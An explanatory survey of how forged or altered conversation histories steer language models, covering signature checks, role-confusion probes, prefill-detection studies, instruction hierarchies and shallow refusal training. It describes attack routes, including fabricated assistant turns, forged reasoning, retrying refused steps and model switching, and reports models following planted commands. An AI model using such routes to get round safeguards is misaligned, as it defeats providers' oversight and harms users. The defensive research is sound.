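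Anthropic introduced the check in phases, starting with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 31 August | Accounts created from this date onwards count as new |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 launches with the check for new accounts |
| 14 September | Developers with older accounts can log edits that would fail the check |
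| 22 September to 7 October | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 launch with the check for new accounts |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launch with the check for all accounts |

According to Anthropic's developer guide with the same title, *Preserved thinking*, the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message must be the same as when Claude wrote the block. If they aren't, the API returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. A block also works only with certain models. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. Anthropic's reasons for the account rule are similar to those for putting the account into a tag. The rule makes harvested transcripts harder to move to a new account after a ban, and it stops a leaked transcript from exposing private information in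 the reasoning.

The check covers much less than a full signature chain would. For example, turns 2 and 4 of a conversation might be Claude's, each beginning with a thinking block. If the client rewrites the visible text of turn 2, the block in turn 4 fails because it depends on turns 1 to 3. The block in turn 2 still passes because it depends only on turn 1. If the client instead changes the visible text of turn 4, both blocks pass because they come before the change.

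The service has nothing to check in a history without thinking blocks. Anthropic requires developers to return the blocks while Claude is in the middle of using a tool, but otherwise lets them leave out blocks from earlier turns. It also accepts assistant turns that Claude didn't write. A developer can therefore send Claude Fable 5.2 an entirely invented conversation, and it will pass the check. A developer who edits a real conversation can choose to have the affected blocks dropped. Claude then answers from the edited text, without the reasoning in those blocks.

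Later thinking blocks don't prove that the turns before them are genuine either. If the client inserts a fabricated turn at the end of the history and Claude then replies, the new thinking block depends on a history that includes the fabrication. From then on, removing the fabricated turn would make the prefix check fail. The check can show that the text hasn't changed since Claude read it, but not who wrote it.

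Developers who want to protect a product against tampering may find the logging option more useful than the errors. It records each thinking block whose earlier context has changed, which would help them notice edits that their own code didn't make. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, recommends similar logging to its customers for auditing transcript edits.

### Legitimate edits

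Most programs that rewrite history do it for good reasons, such as condensing old turns to save space, adding reminders for the model, or changing its tools partway through a job. All of these changes can break the prefix check and would also break a signature chain. Anthropic warns that dropping the affected blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends doing so only as a stopgap while developers update their code.

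Anthropic has built ways to make some of these changes without altering the earlier text. Developers can add a system message in the middle of a conversation, and they can add or remove tools. The API can now also summarise old messages itself and return the summary as a signed block that replaces them, so Anthropic no longer has to trust the client to summarise fairly. But the signature shows only that the API wrote the summary. If one of the old messages was a fabricated agreement, an accurate summary will carry it into the signed block.

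Removing planted instructions from a history can also mean discarding useful reasoning. Anthropic tells developers who remove injected text, secrets or personal data to also remove every thinking block after the point where the material first appears. This is sensible because the later reasoning may repeat the material or rely on it, but the agent also loses any useful work in those blocks. It loses less if the developer finds the material early. For example, if an agent reads a web page with planted instructions at step 3 of a 50-step job, removing the instructions at step 4 loses one or two thinking blocks, while removing them at the end loses nearly all the blocks.

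### Open-weight models

A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the history, the template and the software that would check a signature. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing the model itself so that it rejects any history with an invalid signature. But the model's replies need signatures too, and if they are signed on the user's computer, the user could find the key and sign anything. Sending the replies to a remote server for signing would keep the key safe, but the server couldn't verify that the model had written them rather than the user.

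The user can also retrain the model to skip the check. Signatures are still useful when a company runs an open-weight model behind its own API, because outsiders then have access only to the service. The protection then comes from the company's control of the server, as with a closed model.

### Switching models in mid-conversation

Even an unaltered history may contain turns from a different model. Some services let the user change models during a chat, and others switch automatically to save money or to get past a refusal. The new model receives the old one's replies under the assistant label. If the old model was easier to persuade, its compliant answers become part of the history that the new model continues.

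Anthropic restricts which models can read each other's reasoning, but the restrictions mostly stop less capable models from reading the reasoning of more capable ones. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read thinking blocks from Claude Fable 5.1, so the API leaves them out when a conversation moves from Fable to Opus and restores them if it returns to Fable. This fits the aim of preventing distillation, since the most capable models have the most valuable reasoning and Anthropic doesn't want it to reach less capable models with weaker safeguards.

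A conversation that switches to a stronger model usually keeps its reasoning. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can read reasoning blocks from the smaller Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. For most work users want this, because the stronger model can continue where the smaller one stopped. For steering, however, switching to a stronger model is more worrying than switching to a weaker one. If a user has persuaded a smaller model to treat a harmful request as reasonable, the stronger model may receive both its answer and its reasoning. Those blocks are all genuine and pass every check in Anthropic's scheme.

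How often this works on current models is an open question, and a stronger model may well refuse to continue what a weaker one began. None of the commitment experiments clearly tested a history written by a different model, so they don't settle the question. A direct test would give a strong model the same final request after three different histories: one containing its own answer to an easier request, one containing a weaker model's answer, and one containing neither.

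A service can reduce the risk by adding the model's name to each tag, which at least records which model wrote each turn. It could then have the stronger model review the history before continuing, or start a new conversation with only the user's messages. The second option discards work that the user may want to keep. Anthropic allows even turns from other companies' models to be added to the end of a conversation as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid.

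### Genuine turns obtained by steering

A genuine conversation history can still contain manipulation. A user can steer the model toward a reply one question at a time, even though every reply comes from the right model, in the right order and on the right account. Signatures check only those properties, so they can't distinguish this conversation from an honest one.

Signatures may not even prevent the most efficient version of this. Suppose a user wants three compliant replies in a row and the model has a 10% chance of complying at each step (an invented figure). If the user has to start over after each refusal, only one attempt in 1,000 will succeed (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The average attempt ends after 1.11 replies, so the user needs about 1,110 replies in total. If the user can instead retry just the refused step, each step takes 10 replies on average and the whole conversation takes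 about 30. The finished transcript contains the three compliant replies and none of the refusals, and every tag in it is valid.

A service that keeps the history itself can see the discarded branches. It could limit how often a user may retry after a refusal, leave the refusals in the history, or treat a heavily retried conversation with more suspicion. People also retry because an answer was dull or they made a typing mistake, so a strict limit on all retries would annoy many users who have done nothing wrong. Limiting only retries after refusals would affect fewer users, though it would still catch people whose harmless questions the model wrongly refused.

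## Can a model tell who wrote each part of its context?

If stored records and signatures fail, the model itself would have to recognise that a piece of text isn't from its apparent author. Role labels can help if the text is inside a user message or a web page. But a fabricated turn has the same label as a real one, so the model can judge it only by its content and style.

### Role probes

A model that obeys a command hidden in a web page may have mistaken the command for the user's, or it may have registered it as web text and obeyed anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines the model's hidden states instead. It uses a role probe, a simple classifier that takes the hidden state at one token and estimates which role the model has assigned to that token.

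Ordinary chats make poor training data for such a probe because user messages read like questions, so the probe could identify them by recognising questions instead of detecting the user label. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of web text for each model and put every passage under five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five versions, so the probe could tell them apart only by the label's effect on the hidden state. The researchers added filler text so that the probe couldn't infer the label from the passage's position.

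The probe is linear. For each role r it has a list of weights wᵣ and a constant bᵣ, and it converts the weighted sums into probabilities:

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ)

Here h is the hidden state, and the sum covers all the roles. A token's reasoning score is the probability the probe assigns to the reasoning role, and scores for the other roles are defined the same way.

Ye and colleagues then tried the probe on a real conversation, in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b two questions about growing tomatoes. They ran the text through the model three times, once with the correct labels, once with no labels, and once with the whole conversation inside one user message. For each kind of text, the table gives the probe's average score for its original role.

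| Text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning (reasoning score) | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The model's replies (assistant score) | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| The user's messages (user score) | 74% | 75% | 82% |

Although the probe had learned only from labels, removing or falsifying them made almost no difference. Reasoning inside the user message had a user score of 2%. Ye and colleagues conclude that being labelled as reasoning and sounding like reasoning produce much the same internal state, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

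A high score doesn't necessarily mean the model has made a mistake, because a good model should represent which lines of a pasted chat were the assistant's. It would be a mistake for the model to then treat those lines as its own, but the gardening test doesn't show whether it does.

The pattern held in a larger test on four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, where the labels had only a small effect. When Ye and colleagues put text from 200 real conversations under a tool label, the user's words still had a user score of 76% to 88%, which was 3 to 12 points lower than with the correct label. The assistant's words still had an assistant score of 85% to 98%.

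For system prompts, position matters more than the label. The system score fell steadily as the text went on, and adding more system labels did not restore it. This may explain why models give less priority to instructions late in a long system prompt.

### Does role confusion predict successful attacks?

To connect the scores to behaviour, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise web pages containing a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. They varied only the text around the command across 1,000 attempts, and recorded the average user score of the command's tokens before the model wrote anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Forged reasoning follows the same pattern. It often succeeded against models that otherwise almost never complied, but did so much less often when the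 researchers reworded the same argument in ordinary prose.

Ye and colleagues attribute these successes to role confusion. Keeping the command fixed is a good control, but the surrounding text could have raised the score and the success rate separately, for example by making the command more prominent. This is less likely because the score still predicted success after they accounted for the role that the surrounding text claimed for the command. A more direct test would change the hidden state without changing the text. Ackerman and Panickssery tried something similar against many-shot prompts, and small adjustments had no effect.

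If confusion is measurable before the model replies, a service that runs its own model could look for passages whose score doesn't match their label. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) includes an exploratory test of whether the system score of an untrusted passage can separate planted instructions from harmless text in the same format. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, so guessing would give 0.5. It was 0.82 and 0.63 for a Qwen model, and 0.80 and 0.76 for a Gemma model. The score could help as one signal among several, but a filter that relied on it alone would either miss many attacks or block a lot of ordinary text.

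Nobody outside the large companies can run a role probe on a closed model, but the behaviour of closed models suggests that they still have the problem. In the AgentDojo tests by Edelman and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 followed disguised instructions about as often as real user requests.

### Testing whether models notice altered turns

Reading labels correctly doesn't help a model detect fabricated assistant turns, because those turns carry the assistant label. Detection is hard to test when the fabricated turn contains something harmful. If the model rejects the turn, it may have detected that it didn't write it, or it may be refusing the harmful content.

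Wang, Mahajan and colleagues avoided this problem in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by asking about trivial matters of taste, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They put each of 1,527 questions to every model in seven wordings and kept, for each model, the questions it answered the same way all seven times. This left 652 questions for Claude Opus 4.5.

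The researchers then altered the start of the model's reasoning, the opening words of its answer, or a complete earlier assistant turn, followed by the user's request for a final answer. In the main test, the inserted text favoured the option that the model normally rejects.

The researchers measured detection and resistance. A model detects the insertion if, when asked afterwards, it answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. It resists if its final answer differs from the inserted position, whether or not it mentions the insertion. For detection, the model could reply only "me" or "not me", without reasoning first.

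Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the alterations to its reasoning, 35% of the altered openings and 9% of the altered earlier turns. It raised no false alarms on unaltered conversations. The next table combines detection with resistance. Wang and colleagues report the two middle columns, and the others follow from the overall detection rates.

| What the researchers altered | Detected and resisted | Detected but went along | Resisted without detecting | Neither |
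|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 23% | 11% | 25% | 41% |
| Opening words of the answer | 7% | 28% | 12% | 53% |
| Complete earlier turn | 5% | 4% | 28% | 63% |

The last row matters most for services that no longer accept prefill but still accept client-written turns. Opus 4.5 neither noticed nor resisted 63% of these turns.

Results varied widely across the eight models in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the alterations to its reasoning and 66% of the altered openings, with false alarm rates of up to 4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of either.

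### Resistance without detection

Resistance depended mainly on whether the model disagreed with the inserted text. When the text argued against the model's usual preference rather than for it, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher, depending on the model. Detection in the Claude models depended more on style. When another model reworded the insertion but kept its argument, the odds of detection rose about fivefold in Opus 4.5 and about 23-fold in Haiku 4.5, while resistance hardly changed.

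A model can reject a fabricated position without recognizing that it was fabricated. Wang and colleagues saw this most clearly on 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 49% on questions of taste to 87% on these, but its balanced accuracy at telling altered from unaltered text fell from 67% to 53%, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it attributed the problem to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake.

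A false record of agreement may therefore fail on requests that a model firmly opposes, even when the model takes the record as real. But Opus 4.5 resisted much less on questions where its own answers were less consistent, and the borderline requests in the commitment experiments are probably closer to that kind.

### Stronger questions and earlier warnings

The 9% to 35% detection rates came from a deliberately conservative question. In separate tests, Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, or explained to it how prefill works and what signs to look for. For altered reasoning, balanced accuracy rose from a baseline of 72% in this comparison to 96% when the model reasoned first and 86% when it was given the explanation. With the best questioning, the model caught 95% of these alterations. A question that didn't mention prefill did worse than the standard one for every kind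 of alteration.

For altered earlier turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to between 69% and 72%. This is a large improvement, but many altered turns still go undetected. A balanced accuracy of 70% can mean catching 40% of the alterations with no false alarms, or 50% with a false alarm rate of 10%.

The researchers also tried warning Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that some assistant text might not be its own. Depending on the kind of alteration, this raised resistance by 17 to 45 points and detection by 24 to 28 points. But in conversations with a genuine earlier turn, the model abandoned its own position 12% of the time, compared with 1% without the warning. This does no harm on a question about video games, but an agent in the middle of a long job could throw away good work.

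### What gives an alteration away

A model can have a high detection rate without recognising its own writing. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged altered reasoning, it mentioned something odd about the structure in 97% of its explanations, usually the visible thinking markers the researchers had used to insert the text. Opus rarely writes such markers in a casual chat, so much of its success at detecting altered reasoning probably came from the experiment's format. For altered earlier turns, it mentioned a voice that didn't fit in 69% of its explanations and a contradiction in 50%, typically between the earlier turn and the final answer. Explanations given after the answer are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the experiments on style.

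When the inserted text imitated Opus 4.5's writing more closely, detection fell to 6% for reasoning and to zero for openings and earlier turns. Sonnet 4.5's detection rate for altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. These are the study's most worrying results for catching deliberate forgery, because a forger has good reason to copy the model's style.

Longer and more realistic transcripts contain other clues that have little to do with authorship. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding work and asked whether the models had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim the work if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini wrote "I remember the whole thinking process" about a fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

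A software quirk also affected the results. When the researchers reloaded saved conversations, their testing tool added tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The tags were visible to the models but not in the tool's transcript viewer. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence, and removing them shifted its answers on one set of chats by 24 points.

Skill in one setting didn't carry over to another. Asked the same question in both settings, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding records and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on coding records and 74% on chats. If the models had a general ability to recognise their own writing, their scores should be more even across the two settings.

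Models also rarely mention, unless asked, that a turn isn't theirs. Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in existing conversations and compared 14 models. Several scored well above chance when asked about the replaced turn, and Opus 4.6 scored highest, with an AUROC of 0.80. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked that a turn wasn't theirs, and they seldom did.

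Even this partial ability complicates safety testing. Many safety tests place invented misconduct in the model's earlier turns and check whether the model continues it. In one such test, Opus 4.5 answered afterwards that the turns were not its own for 88% of the transcripts. The test included no genuine transcripts of comparable misconduct, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Still, a model that behaves well in such a test may be reacting to signs of forgery, and it might behave differently after misconduct of its own.

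### Asking models whether they meant it

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) studied harmful requests, which Wang and colleagues mostly avoided. The researchers tested ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,085 requests from four safety benchmarks. Each model answered every request twice, once without a prefill and once after a prefill containing the start of a compliant answer. The researchers then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

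A model "claims" a reply if it answers that it meant it. Some models claim nearly everything and others very little, so the rate for prefilled replies isn't informative alone. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract it from the rate for free replies to get the recognition gap:

Δ = P(claim | free reply) − P(claim | prefilled reply)

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always told the two apart and zero for one that couldn't. The table covers the requests where the prefill changed whether the reply was safe.

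| Model | Free replies claimed | Prefilled replies claimed | Recognition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.5% | 6.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2% | 8.9% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.4% | 23.4% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.2% | 5.9% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2% | 13.0% | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.8% | 12.7% | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.0% | 50.4% | 33.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67.9% | 77.1% | −9.2 |
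| Gemma-3-12B | 41.2% | 27.3% | 14.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 28.0% | 17.1 |

On average, the models claimed 25.3% of the prefilled replies and 48% of the free replies as intended. The second figure is just as much of a problem as the first, because the models disowned about half of what they had really written. Qwen3-4B claimed the smallest share of prefilled replies, but only because it disowned almost everything. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Llama-3.3-70B could barely tell the two kinds of reply apart.

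The wording of the question made a large difference. When Nguyen and colleagues instead asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", Qwen3-14B's gap fell from 74 points to zero. It denied tampering almost every time, for both free and prefilled replies, so its denials could not be used to tell the two apart.

### Recognising harm instead of authorship

A model could get a large recognition gap just by disowning anything harmful. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues used prefills of the same length with harmless, unrelated content, such as the opening of an answer about photosynthesis. Qwen3-14B claimed 84% of these replies, the same as for its free replies. Its 74-point gap therefore seems to come from disowning harmful content, since it accepted even irrelevant openings as its own.

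Gemma-3-27B claimed only 14% of the replies with harmless prefills, compared with 49% of its free replies, so it wasn't reacting to harm alone. It may have recognised that it hadn't written the opening, or it may have called the opening an accident because text about photosynthesis was plainly out of place in answer to a question about something else.

The researchers also edited six of the models to remove the internal direction most closely linked to refusal. In all six, the gap shrank to within 6 points of zero. This supports the idea that the models disown a reply using the same mechanism they use to refuse requests. But the effect is not entirely specific to the refusal direction, since removing a random direction also narrowed the gap in four models, and by about as much in Qwen3-14B.

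There is better evidence that a model can compare a reply with what it was going to write. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether the start of its answer had been prefilled. The question was vague, the prefill was about a specific topic, and the model correctly reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced the internal values the model had stored while reading the question with values from a question about that topic, and the model stopped reporting a prefill. The opposite change made it report a prefill where there was none.

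This suggests that the model does internally compare its reply with a stored expectation. But the comparison detects whether the reply is surprising, not who wrote it, so a fabricated turn that says roughly what the model would have said should pass.

### Training models to recognise prefilled replies

Nguyen and colleagues also used three methods to train nine of the models to claim free replies and deny writing prefilled ones. The recognition gap widened in every model with at least 8 billion parameters. On a benchmark not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B's gap rose from 21 points to between 63 and 67. Most of that gain came from the model claiming 71% to 80% of its own replies, up from 40%.

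The improvement didn't carry over to the question about tampering, so the models had apparently learned how to answer one particular question. In the three models that had any gap on the tampering question before training, the result got worse under all three methods.

The training also made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful prefill. In Gemma-3-27B, the attack success rate rose from 40% to as much as 68%. With a larger judge model, the rate rose in all nine models under every method, except in one case, where it fell by 0.9 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model uses the same weights to continue a prefilled reply and to answer questions about it, so training one behavior affects the other. The many harmful replies in the assistant turns of the training examples may also have contributed, even though the training never rewarded those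 replies directly.

### Changing a word while the model writes

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word such as "scarf" whenever it appeared in a reply the model was still writing. The model then had to continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open-weight models on 100 factual questions, using each of 101 substitute words, for 10,100 trials per model. Nobody asked the models about tampering. Three judge models read the replies and voted on whether the tested model had remarked on the odd word or said that somebody had switched it.

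Models remarked on an odd word in 1% to 46% of replies. They explicitly mentioned a switch in less than 0.1% of replies overall, and no model did so in more than 1.3%. When a model did comment, it usually invented an innocent explanation, such as a typo, a joke or an error in the user's question. Gemma 3 27B explained a stray "scarf" as an attempt to be playful. Some models just corrected the word. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra", stopped, and changed it to Canberra.

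Cetoli also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token it wrote. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a switch was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in an unaltered answer. A rise of 0.54 means that a typical token was about 42% less probable. Cetoli takes this as a sign that every model registers the interference internally, even when it doesn't mention it. The rise alone doesn't show this, because an odd word makes the next words harder to predict no matter who wrote it, and a model would probably show a similar rise while continuing a stranger's garbled sentence.

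The benchmark's design also partly explains the near-zero rate of explicit reports. The switching continued throughout the reply, so any attempt to describe the problem was soon garbled too, and the judges classed between 62% and 97% of replies as derailed. Replies were also limited to 256 tokens. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that models don't volunteer the right explanation than that they couldn't find it if asked.

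### Why the results differ

These studies' results differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the alterations to its reasoning, the models in Nguyen and colleagues' tests denied writing half of their own replies, and almost none of Cetoli's models ever mentioned a switch. Comparisons within each study explain much of this variation.

Detection depends on the kind of alteration. Opus 4.5 detected 35% of altered openings but only 9% of altered earlier turns. It also depends on how the question is worded, as Qwen3-14B's recognition gap was 74 points with one wording and zero with another. Given the same alteration and question, Claude models noticed things that DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-coder did not. Cetoli tested only open-weight models and didn't ask them anything, a combination that the other evidence suggests should produce the lowest rates.

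The studies agree more on which clues the models use. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on style than on labels, and Wang and colleagues found that style drives detection in the Claude models. Other clues include harmful content, contradictions, failed tasks and stray formatting. None of these clues records who wrote the text, and someone who forges a turn can control most of them.

All the models in these tests are older than the best ones available now. Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra may well detect more, particularly since both can reason about a suspicious history before replying. The test with complete earlier turns would be the most useful to repeat on them, because it doesn't need prefill.

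### Can self-report serve as a security check?

Suppose a service asks the model at the end of each conversation whether it wrote all of its turns, and assume for illustration that one conversation in 1,000 contains a fabricated turn. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 would contain fabrications. At Opus 4.5's detection rate of 9%, the service would catch 90 of these and miss 910. It could also raise up to about 5,000 false alarms, more than 50 for each fabrication caught, because zero false alarms on 652 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

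Better questions would raise the detection rate, but a forger who imitates the model's style could lower it again. The forger's text is also in the context when the model answers the security question, so the forger could include a reassuring explanation. Apart from the imitation test, none of these studies tested the models against someone trying to pass the check.

Asking a model whether it wrote a piece of text therefore can't replace checking where the text came from. If a model with few false alarms answers "not me", the service has good reason to examine the conversation, but an answer of "me" is very weak evidence that the model wrote the text. Nguyen and colleagues advise developers to screen outputs in risky settings with an independent guardrail, which can block a harmful reply whether or not the model attributes the earlier turns to itself.

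## Can training teach a model which context to trust?

A model that can't tell who wrote an earlier turn could still respond safely if it didn't treat the turn as permission. Developers have tried to train models to do this by ranking the sources of text, so that when two instructions conflict, the model follows the one from the higher-ranked source. They have also tried to train models to refuse even after starting a harmful reply.

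### Ranking the sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that many attacks work because models give a developer's instructions and a stranger's text the same priority. They ranked system messages first, then user messages, the model's own outputs and finally tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car sales assistant, the model should reply in Spanish when a user asks it to, but should not obey a user who orders it to sell a car for $1.

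To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and spread them across the ranks. They then trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one example, the system message asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text contains an instruction to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The correct answer is "are, output", the verbs in that instruction.

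The researchers produced answers like this by giving a model an extra warning not to follow instructions in the text. They discarded the answers that still followed the planted instruction, then trained on the rest with the warning removed.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo with the method and compared it with a version that had similar training but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on types of attack that weren't in the training data, such as jailbreaks and instructions planted in tools other than a web browser. Training worked much better than just stating the ranking in the system message. But the trained model did worse on two tests of harmless requests, one with ordinary questions about the system message and one with requests worded like jailbreaks.

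The ranking puts the model's outputs below the user's messages, but none of the training sets that Wallace and colleagues describe puts the conflicting instruction in an earlier assistant turn. An earlier agreement also usually isn't an instruction. Demonstrations in which the assistant complies contain no instruction for a higher-ranked message to override, so a model could rank every instruction correctly and still continue the pattern.

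### Newer methods and tests

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* reviews the methods that followed.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lists earlier methods for training models to rank instructions by priority. One adds a learned signal to every token to mark its role, and several use reasoning or reinforcement learning to train models on conflicts between system and user messages. Earlier published methods used at most three or four priority levels. The paper extends the ranking to five and penalises more severe violations more heavily.

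Tests have grown too, and *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) summarises two of them. IHEval, from 2025, has 3,538 examples and ranks conversation history between user messages and tool outputs. The best open model in that study resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly, though newer models may do better. The second benchmark covers 2,336 scenarios and 37 model variants. Models that reliably put the system message above the user's did not reliably handle conflicts in tool outputs well.

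That second benchmark comes from *IH-Benchmark* (2026), which also criticizes IHEval for using prewritten tool calls and outputs in its tool tasks, so the model never chooses or runs a tool itself. An agent that has just decided to open a web page may treat the result differently from a page somebody else put into its history.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules they want their models to follow. The table compares the 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) with Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026).

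| Kind of text | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | OpenAI's system messages outrank developer messages, and both outrank the user | Claude should trust the developer much as an employee trusts a manager, within Anthropic's limits |
| User's message | The model follows it unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction | Claude should trust the user somewhat less than the developer, but developers can't remove certain user protections |
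| Tool output | It has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants some | Instructions in it are information, not commands |
| Quoted text and shared documents | They have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants some | Instructions in them are information, not commands |
| Model's own earlier turns | They have no authority and must not change how the model interprets higher-ranked rules | They are not among the listed sources of instructions |

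OpenAI has updated its rules since then, but the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention the ranking. The rules set out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and it acknowledges that the models don't fully follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for measuring how closely models follow the rules.

OpenAI deals with fabricated turns more directly by telling the model that developers may send assistant messages the model didn't write. It gives assistant messages no authority, even genuine ones. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss is less strict because it ranks assistant messages above tool messages.

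Anthropic relies more on judgement and describes its order of trust as "not a strict hierarchy". If text in a user's turn claims to come from the developer and Claude can't verify this, Claude should trust it only as much as it would trust the user. Claude can be less wary if the text asks it to be more cautious, since it would accept that request from the user anyway. When Claude directs other copies of itself, it should treat their outputs as information rather than instructions. By the same reasoning, Claude's own earlier turns would be information too, but Anthropic doesn't state this in its rules on sources of instructions.

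Neither set of trust rules settles how far an earlier assistant turn binds the model, but the model can't just ignore its past replies. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip, and the assistant proposes a plan with a $4,000 budget and asks whether it looks right. If the user answers "yes", they have authorised the plan, but the $4,000 figure appears only in the assistant's turn. The model has to read that turn to know what the user agreed to, even though the turn has no authority of its own.

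### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Ranking sources doesn't help much once a reply has begun with the wrong words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced this problem to where refusal training has its effect. Split a harmful reply into its opening and the rest:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful rest | harmful opening)

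Training can make the product tiny by reducing only the first factor, the probability of a harmful opening. Suppose the factors start at an invented 0.6 and 0.9, which gives 54%. If training cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.09%, and the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But when a prefill supplies the opening, the probability of a harmful continuation is still 90%.

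To find out whether real models work like this, Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. They gave both versions of a model the same harmful request and the first k − 1 tokens of a harmful answer, then compared their probabilities for token k. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

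Dₖ = Σᵥ P_chat(v) × ln[P_chat(v) / P_base(v)]

The sum covers every possible next token v. Across 330 requests, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would.

The reverse test gave a similar result. When the researchers started the base Llama's replies with a short refusal phrase, its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had had no refusal training, but it had learned from its training text how refusals usually continue.

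Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People who write example replies don't normally give half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback on its own replies, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, it rarely reaches the later tokens that need correcting.

### Training on recoveries

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tested training on the missing examples. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to produce the refusal given only the request. The other half, they also gave it the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal. To keep the model useful, they mixed in harmless instructions with the model's original answers.

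The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful reply after a harmful prefill.

| Length of prefill | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training slightly lowered the model's win rate against an older model on AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also reduced the success rate of two attacks that don't use prefill, in one case from 36.5% to 18.4%.

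These are large improvements from very few examples, but the longest prefill in the test was well within the range used in training. The experiment also tested only text inserted into the reply in progress. A fabricated turn is a finished message, often followed by a new user message, so training a model to break off mid-reply doesn't necessarily teach it to disregard a fabricated agreement from three turns earlier.

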